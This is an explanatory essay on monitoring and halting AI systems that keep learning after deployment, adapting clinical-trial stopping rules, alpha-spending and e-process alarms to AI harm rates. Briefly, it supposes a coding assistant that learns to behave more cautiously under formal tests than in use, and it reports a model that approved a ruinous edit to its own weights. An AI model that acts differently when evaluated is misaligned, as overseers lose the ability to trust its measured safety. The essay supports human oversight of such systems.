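# Monitoring and halting AI systems that keep learning while deployed

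## How a deployed AI system keeps learning, and what there is to decide

Continual learning is change in an AI system's behaviour through training or self-editing after release, while people are using it. A support chatbot that rewrites its own instructions after complaints learns in this way, and so does a coding assistant whose maker retrains it several times a day on how programmers react to its suggestions. The learning is meant to make the system better at its job, but it can also make the system more harmful, gradually and without anyone having decided on it, and users may be the first to find out. So whoever runs such a system has to keep counting harm while it runs, decide how much evidence is enough to act on, and know what action to take. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades in clinical trials, where results accumulate while patients are still taking the treatment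 and someone has to decide whether to continue.

### The frozen model and the moving one

A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the developer stops adjusting the weights, so an outside evaluator tests the same model that people later use. Developers still improve their models by collecting feedback, training a new version and evaluating it before release, but they don't train a version while it is in use.

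Hospitals mostly work the same way. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, call this "linear" deployment and say that few hospitals have updated a deployed model even occasionally. They propose "dynamic" deployment, in which the system keeps changing after release in response to signals such as readmissions within 30 days or the minutes a physician spends on each note. They treat linear deployment, with its frozen model, as the special case of a dynamic system with no feedback loops. In their account, retraining the model is only one way to update the system. Someone can also rewrite the prompt, add a tool, or switch to another vendor's underlying model, and each of these matters for safety because it changes how the system behaves.

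### Four ways of learning in use

The most literal form of learning after deployment updates the model's weights as users react. The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights shift when programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so that the model in month six differs from the model in month one. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* gives social media feeds as a rough existing example, since they adjust in real time to what each person looks at. For language models, the work is still largely research. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) extract reusable lessons from records of users' sessions and then train those lessons into the weights. The persistent obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to overwrite what it knew before when it learns something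 new.

Other systems adapt to incoming data that has no labels. A label is the truth about a case, learned later, against which people can judge the system's output. Google's Titans design, which Transformer also describes, puts a small memory module beside a large core model. The module updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the core stays fixed. Surprise takes the place of feedback in this design, but it doesn't show whether what the module learned is good for anyone.

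A deployed system can also keep learning through frequent checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model that developers can test, release or restore. The developer collects live feedback, trains a new checkpoint on it, tests the result and swaps it in. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding company Cursor does this as often as every five hours. Each version is still tested before release, as in the older, slower life cycle, but for an outside evaluator whose work takes weeks, the updates are effectively continuous.

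Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor, can learn without any change to their weights by saving notes for later sessions or revising their own instructions. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (2026) presents one software company's pattern for building such agents as something anyone can copy. The Oxford essay would not count memory as continual learning, because looking up a stored note leaves the model unchanged. It also has a practical reason for the distinction, which is that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. A bad reply looks the same to the user whether it came from a stored note or from the weights, so an operator who counts harm has to count both.

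The distinction between self-editing agents and weight updates is also becoming less clear. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. They blocked every ordinary training method, so the model had to use code to write the new values itself. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. In five of the first eight sessions that included a check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit and kept its original weights. A 9-billion-parameter model in the same family, working without that extra check, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. This laboratory demonstration on mathematics is very different from a live service, but it shows that a system can approve a ruinous update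 to itself.

### What runs at the end of 2026

The leading chat models still appear to serve fixed weights between releases. Transformer and the Oxford essay both said so in January, and on 19 November Fan and colleagues still started from the premise that developers train a language model once and then freeze it. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights, and when it seems to remember a user, it is using a separate store of notes. These are outsiders' descriptions, and the Oxford essay criticises how little the companies disclose about when they update. The laboratories' own writing gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, places a Claude that continuously improves itself in an undated future. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with two researchers who have founded a company to build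 agents that learn from their own experience, likewise presents such agents as a goal.

Releases have sped up, however. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) listed two successive OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, that launched a week apart in September.

Learning through memory and revised instructions is much further along. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter from late summer 2026, counts more than 20 startups built around some form of continual learning. The systems already arriving keep useful memories, analyse records of their own work and propose changes to their instructions, often with a person approving each change. The newsletter argues that routine weight updates are harder to sell because businesses first want answers about poisoned data, forgetting, audits and how to undo a mistake. That seems right, and it means the forms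 of learning now spreading fastest are also the easiest to reverse.

### Why an evaluation expires

An evaluation applies to the version that the evaluators tested. The Oxford essay describes how CodeBot could change after passing one. It has legitimate conversations with security researchers about software flaws and gets better at exploiting such flaws. Users push back when it refuses a request, and many of them have good reasons. Because CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it starts to give way more often. It may also learn to recognise the style of a formal test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere. These are thought experiments, and none of them involves an attack. But they rest on the fact that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it knows, so further training can erode it.

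How quickly does the old result lose its value? *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, has a measure of drift that helps to answer this. Let $g_t(x)$ be the type of outcome that version $t$ gives to request $x$. The drift between one version and the next is the share of requests on which the outcome changes:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

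Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the mix of requests. *RADE* records outcomes such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a person, but suppose that $g$ records only whether a reply is harmful. If the tested version had harm rate $p_0$, then after $T$ updates the harm rate $p_T$ can be no higher than

$$p_T \le p_0 + D_{0,1} + D_{1,2} + \dots + D_{T-1,T}$$

because a request that got a harmless reply at the start and gets a harmful one now must have switched at some update along the way. Say the evaluators measured a harm rate of 1%, and each update flips the verdict on one request in a thousand. After ten updates the original evaluation can no longer rule out a rate of 2%. At one update every five hours, that takes about two days.

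This is a worst case. Changes can cancel out, and many will be improvements, so *RADE* treats drift as a reason to inspect the affected requests, not as a failure in itself. But the upper limit rises with every update that changes anything, and only a new test can lower it.

The obvious remedy, testing every version thoroughly, is hard to carry out. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the models that control robots, calls exhaustive retesting impractical because the range of possible inputs is so large and the outputs vary at random. The Oxford essay warns that tests can also leak into the data the system learns from, so that it gets better at passing them without getting safer. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review of trial designs, notes that a randomised trial usually takes a year or more, so the model it tests may be out of date by the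 time the results arrive.

### Two decisions and four responses

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 replies a day. At release, 1% of its replies were seriously harmful, such as medical advice that would injure someone who followed it, and the operator judged that rate acceptable given the good the other replies did. The assistant has been learning from its users ever since. The operator now wants to know whether learning has raised the rate to 2%, from 100 harmful replies a day to 200.

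Operators can judge whether the current version is causing too much harm by checking its recent replies. Deciding whether further learning is worthwhile requires a forecast, because it depends on versions that do not exist yet. A system may be too harmful now but still worth updating. For example, its harm rate might be 2% and falling, down from 3%, because the updates are working, in which case stopping them would prolong the harm. Another system's rate might be an acceptable 1%, even though its last fifty updates have improved nothing and each new one still carries some risk of doing damage.

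Halting learning can also cost money. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations that entered production over time. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Those alternatives included other ways of updating a model, so the figure doesn't show what a fully frozen model would have cost, but it does suggest that learning well can save a significant amount of money. However, Rosenthal and colleagues think the risks of continual learning might outweigh the benefits in surgical robotics and in fully autonomous systems with no human in the loop.

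An operator who decides to act has four basic responses, which can be combined. This is how each would work if the assistant's rate really has risen from 1% to 2%.

| Response | What happens to learning | What users meet | Harmful replies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops | The current version | About 200 |
| Rollback | Stops, or restarts from the earlier checkpoint | An earlier checkpoint | About 100 at first, if requests have stayed the same |
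| Restricted use | Stops or continues | The current version, for some requests only | Depends on which requests the operator diverts |
| Withdrawal | Stops, since there is no more live feedback | Nothing | None |

Halting learning prevents further bad updates but does not by itself undo the last one, so the assistant keeps giving 200 harmful replies a day for as long as people use it.

An AI system can also get worse after its learning is halted. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation over a period when nobody changed their parameters or decision thresholds. All four drifted away from their validation results. Their calibration, meaning how well predicted risks match what actually happens, often declined before other measures did, and this decline was associated with changes in how and when staff recorded data. These results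 show that a frozen model can get worse, but four anonymous systems in one organisation are weak evidence of how fast this happens in general.

Rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one, but it also discards anything useful the system has learned since. It has to cover every part that changed. Restoring last month's weights does little good if the agent then reads the harmful instructions it wrote for itself last week. And if the system resumes learning from the same feedback, it may well learn the same behavior again.

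Restricted use is already common elsewhere. Last Week in AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. In the same way, an operator could send risky requests to a frozen copy, which no longer learns. This helps only if most of the harm comes from requests the operator can recognise. Only withdrawing the system is certain to end the harm, but that also ends the 9,800 acceptable replies a day.

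### What an alarm can get wrong

The operator never sees the true harm rate, only a sample of replies, each labeled by a reviewer as seriously harmful or not. An alarm is a rule that signals when the evidence of harm in such a sample crosses a set limit. It can go wrong by signaling when the rate is still acceptable (a false alarm) or by failing to signal when the rate has risen (a missed alarm).

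Suppose reviewers label 1,000 replies drawn at random. They would find 10 harmful replies on average if the true rate is 1%, and 20 if it is 2%, though the count would vary by chance. If 16 or more harmful replies trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm at the 1% rate is about 5%, and the chance of missing a rise to 2% is about 15%. A lower threshold would miss fewer rises but cause more false alarms. Labeling more replies reduces both errors. With only 100 replies and a threshold of four, the chance of missing a rise to 2% is about 86%.

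All this assumes the labels are available. In Kopanitsa's hospital systems they came late, because outcomes took time to happen and staff took time to record them. Missing inputs and delayed data gave earlier warning of problems.

The operator also needs the old 1% and the new 2% to measure the same thing. Developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult or adversarial, and failure rates on those prompts cannot be compared with rates on ordinary traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. Developers run the new model on real contexts from production before release, estimate how often it misbehaves, then repeat the same measurement on live traffic after release. A frozen copy can also help find the cause of a rise. If the copy also gives harmful replies 2% of the time on this month's requests, then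 the requests have changed, learning probably did not cause the rise, and a rollback would achieve little.

In practice, labels arrive every day, and operators check them repeatedly rather than once after 1,000 replies. Each analysis of the data so far, made while the deployment continues, is an interim look. Interim looks let an operator catch harm early, but at each one the count may exceed the limit by chance, so a rule with a 5% risk of false alarm at one look has a higher risk over many.

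## Statistical theory for a trial with a planned end: stopping rules and alpha-spending

Five looks at accumulating data, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a combined risk of about 14%. If each look used separate data, the combined risk would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. The actual risk is lower because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so their results tend to agree. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of teaching slides on clinical trials, gives a risk of 8.3% for two equally spaced looks, 14.2% for five and 24.8% for twenty. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain. These figures are for a two-sided test, which signals when results are surprisingly bad or surprisingly good. For an alarm that signals only when there is too much harm, five looks give a risk of about 13%.

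By 1969, statisticians had worked out that repeatedly testing data as it accumulates raises the risk of a false positive. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit a two-page note by McPherson with explaining this to doctors. McPherson showed that ten tests raise a 5% risk to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% for each test brings it back to 5%. Software companies later had the same problem when comparing two versions of a web page. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives a false-positive rate of 26.1% for an experimenter who tests after every observation, and criticizes at least one testing framework for supplying code that automatically stops an experiment at the first significant result.

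### Wald's test

One solution is the sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for checking the data after every observation. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in response to a wartime problem that the economist Milton Friedman and his colleague W. Allen Wallis met as analysts at Columbia University, and he published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Coleman recounts the origin of the problem in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*.

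The test chooses between two exact hypotheses. For the assistant, these are that 1% of replies are seriously harmful and that 2% are. After each labeled reply, the operator works out how many times more probable the labels so far would be at 2% than at 1%:

$$\lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f_1(X_i)}{f_0(X_i)}$$

Here $X_i$ is the label of reply $i$, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ are its probabilities at the 2% and 1% rates. If the ratio reaches an upper limit $B$, the operator stops and concludes that the rate is 2%. If it falls to a lower limit $A$, the operator stops and accepts 1%. While the ratio is between the two limits, the reviewers label another reply.

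The limits follow from the two error rates that the operator is willing to accept. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ the chance of a miss. Every sequence of labels that ends at the upper limit is at least $B$ times as probable at 2% as at 1%. Together, these sequences have probability $1-\beta$ at the 2% rate and $\alpha$ at the 1% rate, so $1-\beta \ge B\alpha$. The same argument at the lower limit gives $\beta \le A(1-\alpha)$. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that both inequalities are close to equalities in standard cases, which gives

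$$B \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad A \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a running total. Each harmful reply adds $\ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693$ and each harmless one adds $\ln(0.98/0.99) = -0.0102$, so one harmful reply cancels out about 68 harmless ones. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, the alarm sounds when the total reaches $\ln 18 = 2.89$, and the operator accepts the 1% rate when it falls to $\ln 0.105 = -2.25$. Five harmful replies among the first 60 are enough for an alarm, and 222 harmless replies in a row are enough to accept.

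If the true rate is 2%, the total rises by an average of $0.02 \times 0.693 - 0.98 \times 0.0102 = 0.0039$ per reply. The test ends with the total near 2.89 nine times in ten and near −2.25 otherwise, for an average of 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.0039 gives an expected length of about 610 replies. The same calculation for a true rate of 1% gives about 640. Real tests run somewhat longer because a harmful reply can make the total overshoot the upper limit, but they still need far fewer replies than a fixed-length test with the same error rates, which needs about 1,200.

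Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis. The proof applies only when the true rate is one of the two that the operator named. At a true rate of 1.44%, the effects of harmful and harmless replies on the total cancel out on average, so the total has no trend and the assistant's test takes about 920 replies on average. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in some problems the sequential test needs more observations on average than a fixed-size test when the true value lies between the two hypotheses.

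### Limits for a planned number of looks

Clinical trials rarely analyse their results after every patient. An independent data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) reviews interim data, typically once or twice a year. Trial statisticians therefore developed group-sequential designs, which fix the number of analyses in advance and require stronger evidence at each one than a single analysis would, so that the combined risk of a false alarm stays at the chosen level.

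They state the limits as z-scores. A z-score is the distance between a result and its expected value, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of random spread. A one-sided test with a 2.5% false-alarm risk and a single look has a limit of 1.96. These are the limits for five equally spaced looks with the same total risk:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
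| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 |

Pocock's limit is the same at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's starts very high and falls in proportion to one over the square root of the look number. The Haybittle-Peto rule, in the version here, allows a 0.1% risk at each of the first four looks and leaves the remaining 2.1% for the last. It is simple and works whatever the timing of the looks, but its limit drops suddenly at the last look, which can produce an odd result. A z-score of 3.0 at the fourth look would not stop the trial, but if the z-score then fell to 2.1 at the last look, the trial would declare an effect.

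Suppose reviewers plan to label 10,000 of the assistant's replies and count the harmful ones after every 2,000. At a 1% rate, they expect 20 harmful replies by the first look and 100 by the last. At the first look, they would stop at 31 under Pocock's rule, 34 under Haybittle-Peto and 41 under O'Brien-Fleming. The O'Brien-Fleming limit is about 20 above the expected count at every look, reaching 121 at the last, whereas Pocock's limit is about 11 above it at the first look and 24 above it at the last.

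Trial statisticians generally prefer O'Brien-Fleming limits, and Pocock himself recommends against his own procedure. There are good reasons to distrust an early result, since early patients may be unrepresentative, early counts are small, and staff may still be learning the protocol. O'Brien-Fleming limits also require few extra patients. In a SISCER example with four looks, a trial that would need 165 patients per group without monitoring needs 168 with O'Brien-Fleming-type limits and 195 with Pocock-type ones.

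The high early limit protects a drug trial from declaring a benefit too soon, but it is a serious drawback for an alarm about harm because it would leave users exposed for longer. If the assistant's true rate is 2%, the reviewers have about a 94% chance of stopping at the first look under Pocock's rule and only about 46% under O'Brien-Fleming.

Stopping at the first crossing also distorts the estimated effect size, because a trial is most likely to stop when chance has exaggerated the result. An operator who measures the harm rate from the same labels that triggered the alarm will therefore tend to overestimate it. A fresh sample would give a less biased estimate.

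### Alpha-spending

These designs assume equally spaced looks at the data, but real boards do not meet that way. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, trace their more flexible method to the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. Its board planned seven meetings and used O'Brien-Fleming limits. At the sixth, the z-score was 2.82 against a limit of 2.23, and after considerable discussion the trial ended almost a year early. But the board had scheduled its meetings by the calendar, so the number of deaths between them varied. Critics also asked what the limits would have been if the board had wanted an extra meeting.

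Lan and DeMets answered this in 1983 with alpha-spending. The statisticians fix a total false-alarm chance $\alpha$ and a function saying how much of it they may have used by any stage of the trial. The stage is the information fraction $t$, the share of the planned evidence already in hand. For the assistant this would be replies labeled so far divided by replies planned. In a survival trial it is deaths so far divided by deaths expected by the end. The function starts at zero when $t=0$ and reaches $\alpha$ when $t=1$. The two standard choices imitate the older limits:

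$$\alpha_{\text{OBF}}(t) = 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right], \qquad \alpha_{\text{Pocock}}(t) = \alpha \ln\left(1 + (e-1)t\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. For a two-sided test at 5%, statisticians can apply the function to each side with $\alpha = 2.5\%$ and add the results. Cumulative spending at five equal looks is then:

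| Share of planned information | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001% | 1.48% |
| 40% | 0.08% | 2.62% |
| 60% | 0.76% | 3.54% |
| 80% | 2.44% | 4.32% |
| 100% | 5.00% | 5.00% |

The statistician uses the spending function to calculate the limit for each look in turn. SISCER gives the example of a trial that expects 200 deaths, with a one-sided risk of 2.5% and O'Brien-Fleming-type spending. The first look comes at 58 deaths, so $t = 0.29$ and the function allows a risk of 0.003%. If the treatment had no effect, the z-score would exceed 4.00 with that probability, so 4.00 is the first limit. The second look comes at 110 deaths, where the function allows a total risk of 0.25%. Software finds that a second limit of 2.81 makes the chance of crossing at either look equal to 0.25%. At the end, the remaining risk gives a limit of 1.97, barely above the 1.96 used in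 a trial with no interim looks.

With alpha-spending, a board does not have to choose the number or timing of its looks beforehand, so it could try to cheat by looking more often when the results get close to the limit. DeMets and Lan report that with the common spending functions, even more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a trend changes the overall risk of a false positive very little, although a determined effort with a badly chosen function could double it.

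The method does need an estimate of the total number of events, and overestimating it makes the alarm much harder to set off. Even a good estimate can be far off. According to the software manual *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996), the designers of the heart-attack trial expected 628 deaths, but later data suggested about 400. At the last look there had been 318 deaths, which is 51% of the original estimate and 80% of the later one. Under O'Brien-Fleming-type spending, the cumulative false-alarm allowance at that point would be about 0.3% with the original estimate and 2.4% with the later one.

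### Harm, benefit and futility

The rules described so far treat benefit and harm alike, as many trials do, but there is a strong case for requiring less evidence to stop for harm. When a trial stops early for benefit, its results have to persuade doctors who were not in it, and they provide less evidence about side effects and particular groups of patients. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the US drug regulator, therefore calls for highly persuasive results before a trial stops for efficacy, and enough patients and follow-up to judge safety. If a new drug seems to be killing people, the board does not need to establish precisely how many before it protects the remaining patients, and doctors can simply continue not to prescribe the drug.

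After two drugs for irregular heartbeat increased deaths in the first phase of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the second phase tested a third. For this phase, the monitoring board accepted a higher risk of a false alarm for harm (5%) than for benefit (2.5%). If the data were analyzed only once, that would lower the z-score threshold for harm from 1.96 to 1.64.

This reasoning seems to apply more strongly to a learning AI system. A false alarm in a trial can end a useful drug's development, while an operator who halts learning by mistake can usually investigate and restart it. The 5% limit is only a convention, and an operator who loses little by pausing could sensibly accept a higher risk of a false alarm. The argument is weaker if the operator responds to an alarm by withdrawing the system, or by rolling it back and losing months of improvement.

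A board can also stop a trial for futility, which means the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. This can be true of a completely harmless drug. A harm limit concerns the evidence already collected, whereas a futility rule forecasts the final result. The FDA draft recommends nonbinding futility rules, so that a board can continue past one without increasing the chance of a false claim of benefit. This is possible if the statisticians set the efficacy limits as though the futility rule did not exist, because stopping for futility can then only prevent false claims. Some designs instead make the rule binding and relax the efficacy limits in exchange, but these designs no longer control the chance of a false claim if the board overrides the rule.

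For a learning system, the counterpart of a futility rule is the forecast of whether further updates are worth their risk.

### What a learning system lacks

Alpha-spending requires a known total amount of information, a treatment that stays the same, and an outcome chosen in advance. A deployed system that keeps learning has no natural total because nobody plans when it will give its last reply. An operator can set one, but every choice has a drawback. For example, if the operator treats each month as a separate trial with a 5% false-alarm risk, the risk of at least one false alarm over a year is 46%.

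Treating the whole year as one trial controls the risk of a false alarm but makes the alarm slow. Suppose reviewers label 100 replies a day and the operator uses O'Brien-Fleming-type spending with a one-sided false-alarm risk of 5%. The alarm sounds when harmful labels exceed their expected number by about 37. If the rate of harmful replies rises from 1% to 2%, reviewers find one more harmful reply a day on average, so detection takes about 37 days. At 10,000 replies a day, users receive about 3,700 extra harmful replies before the alarm. Wald's test would reach a decision in about six days on average. Pocock-type spending would also be faster than O'Brien-Fleming, but both require an end date.

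Wald's test needs no planned end date, but it stops once it reaches a decision. After it accepts the 1% rate, it can't detect a change caused by a later update. The operator can restart it, but if the rate stays at 1%, about one run in 20 would end in a false alarm. CUSUM, a running total that restarts at zero, is designed for monitoring with no planned end.

The lack of a stable treatment is the deeper problem. Pooling all the labels makes sense when they measure the same thing, but if the system changes, good results from old versions can hide bad results from the new one. Suppose reviewers have labeled 5,000 replies from earlier versions and found 50 harmful, or 1%. An update then doubles the rate, and the next 1,000 labels include 20 harmful replies. The z-score is 3.2 for the last 1,000 labels alone, but only 1.3 for the pooled labels, which is too low to trigger an alarm under any of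 the rules above.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the inequalities behind Wald's limits still hold when observations are neither independent nor identically distributed, although the formulas for expected length do not. To use the limits, however, the operator must be able to calculate the probability of each label under both hypotheses, given everything that came before. Nobody has a model that can supply these probabilities for a system whose updates depend on how users react. E-processes, which are running measures of evidence that rarely grow large unless there is excess harm, avoid much of this difficulty.

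Adaptive trials resemble learning systems in that they change while they run, but the FDA draft covers only changes that the designers planned before the trial began, such as choosing between two doses at an interim look. Both doses exist from the start and neither changes, whereas a learning system produces versions that nobody could have listed beforehand.

Choosing the outcome in advance is the easiest requirement for an operator to meet. The operator can, for example, write a definition of "seriously harmful medical advice" and train reviewers to apply it. But the definition may not stay adequate. DeMets and Lan ask trial designers whether they are monitoring the outcome they care about or a convenient substitute, and the gap between the two is more dangerous when the system keeps learning. A system that users reward for agreeing with them might become manipulative without giving more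 bad medical advice, and the alarm would not go off. Monitoring more outcomes helps, but each needs its own share of the false-alarm risk.

A test before release meets all three requirements. The developer freezes a checkpoint, decides how many replies reviewers will label, and writes down what counts as harmful. The information total is then known, the model stays the same until the test ends, and spending works as it does in a drug trial. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) build on this idea in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They allow a manufacturer to propose any modification, so they treat each one as a separate model. Each candidate becomes ineligible for approval after a maximum waiting time, which gives its test a planned end. Some of their approval policies use group-sequential tests within that period. They developed those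 policies for a population that does not change, but acknowledge that changes over time are likely in any long-running process.

The guarantee covers one checkpoint at a time. At Cursor's fastest pace, a new version every five hours, a release test with a 5% false-alarm risk would wrongly reject a sound update about once every four days. Controlling errors over an unlimited series of updates requires an error budget for the whole deployment.

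## Statistical theory for monitoring without a planned end

An alarm on a system with no end date needs a guarantee that holds across all the checks the operator makes, however many there are. Statisticians get one by treating evidence as winnings in a betting game. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a skeptic who bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. The more money she makes, the stronger the evidence against it.

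### Evidence as winnings

For the assistant, the hypothesis is that each reply has at most a 1% chance of being seriously harmful, whatever happened before it. The skeptic starts with one dollar and bets on each label in turn. A harmful reply doubles her money, and a harmless one leaves her with 98/99 of it. If the rate is exactly 1%, her average return per dollar is

$$0.01 \times 2 + 0.99 \times \frac{98}{99} = 1$$

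She loses money on average if the rate is below 1% and can expect to profit only if it is above 1%. The two payoffs are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test, 0.02/0.01 and 0.98/0.99. Ramdas and colleagues explain that she should use these payoffs because, if the true rate is 2%, no other bet makes the logarithm of her money grow faster on average.

Her wealth is an e-process. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever she stops, even if she decides when to stop after seeing the results. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, follows from this. If $E_n$ is her wealth after $n$ labels and harm is acceptable, then

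$$\Pr\left(E_n \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

To see why, suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has 20 dollars. If her chance of ever getting there were more than 5%, her expected wealth on stopping would be more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ dollar. But she started with 1 dollar, and fair bets can't raise her expected wealth. So if an alarm sounds when her wealth reaches 20 dollars, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%.

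Because the guarantee includes the word "ever", the operator can check after every reply, skip a month, or keep going because the latest numbers look worrying, and the 5% still holds. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if people look at the results before deciding whether to continue. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

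The bet also avoids much of the modeling problem that a learning system poses for Wald's test. The operator doesn't need to know the probability of each label, only that it stays at or below 1% when harm is acceptable. Updates can arrive at any time and can depend on how users reacted to earlier replies. The 2% affects how fast the money grows if something is wrong, but the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on it.

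Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply the same idea to deployed models in general. Their skeptic's wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \epsilon)\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the harm from output $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable average, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which she has to fix before seeing $z_i$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1.01$, this is the doubling bet above. Since $z_i$ can be a fraction, reviewers could also grade how severe each harm was. However, they still have to draw the replies at random from ordinary traffic. A sample of replies that users complained about could set off the alarm even if nothing had changed.

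Five harmful replies raise the logarithm of the skeptic's wealth by $5 \times 0.693 = 3.47$, and the alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches $\ln 20 = 3.00$. Each harmless reply subtracts 0.0102, so the alarm sounds if fewer than about 47 harmless replies come before the fifth harmful one. If 2% of replies are harmful from the start, the alarm takes about 770 replies on average.

A bet designed for a rate of 2% can miss a smaller rise. At a true rate of 1.3%, the logarithm of the skeptic's wealth falls on average, so her wealth almost certainly shrinks toward zero in the long run, even though the rate is too high. The usual remedy is a mixture, in which she divides her dollar equally among bets designed for, say, 1.25%, 1.5%, 2% and 5%, and adds up the results. The total is still an e-process, provided she chooses the shares before seeing the data. She ends up with at least a quarter of what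 the best of the four bets would have earned from the full dollar. At a true rate of 2%, splitting the dollar delays the alarm by at most about 350 replies on average.

### Intervals that hold at every look

An operator usually wants to know the harm rate as well as whether to sound an alarm. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, but only at a single look that the operator planned in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate $\theta$:

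$$\Pr\left(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n\right) \ge 0.95$$

One way to build the interval is to imagine a separate skeptic betting against each possible harm rate. At any moment, the interval contains the rates whose skeptics have not yet reached 20 dollars.

The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider than ordinary ones. After 10,000 labeled replies, 100 of them harmful, an ordinary interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. A simple confidence sequence, built from bets spread evenly over rates from zero to 5%, gives an interval from about 0.7% to 1.4%. The extra width seems reasonable, because the interval can go on a dashboard and anyone can act on it at any time. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas build alarms for deployed models from such sequences.

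These intervals assume that there is one true rate. If an update changes that rate, an interval based on all the labels may describe neither the old version nor the new one. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses this assumption to detect change in models that predict when borrowers will repay mortgages early. Its monitor starts a new confidence sequence every month and signals a change when the sequences no longer share any value.

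### The cost of a long good record

A single e-process is slow to detect harm that begins late. While the assistant's harm rate is 1%, the logarithm of the skeptic's wealth falls by an average of 0.0031 per reply. After 10,000 replies it is about −31, so her initial dollar has shrunk to about three trillionths of a cent. If an update then doubles the harm rate, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.0039 per reply and takes about 8,700 replies to get from −31 to the alarm threshold of 3. If reviewers label 100 of the assistant's 10,000 daily replies, the alarm takes 87 days, and users meanwhile receive about 8,700 more harmful replies than they would have at the old rate.

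Each additional 1,000 replies of good behavior adds about 800 replies to the delay. Timans and colleagues derive a similar pattern for their monitor, whose delay grows in proportion to how late the change comes. Using only recent data can shorten the delay, but they warn that it raises the chance of a false alarm when those data happen to be misleading.

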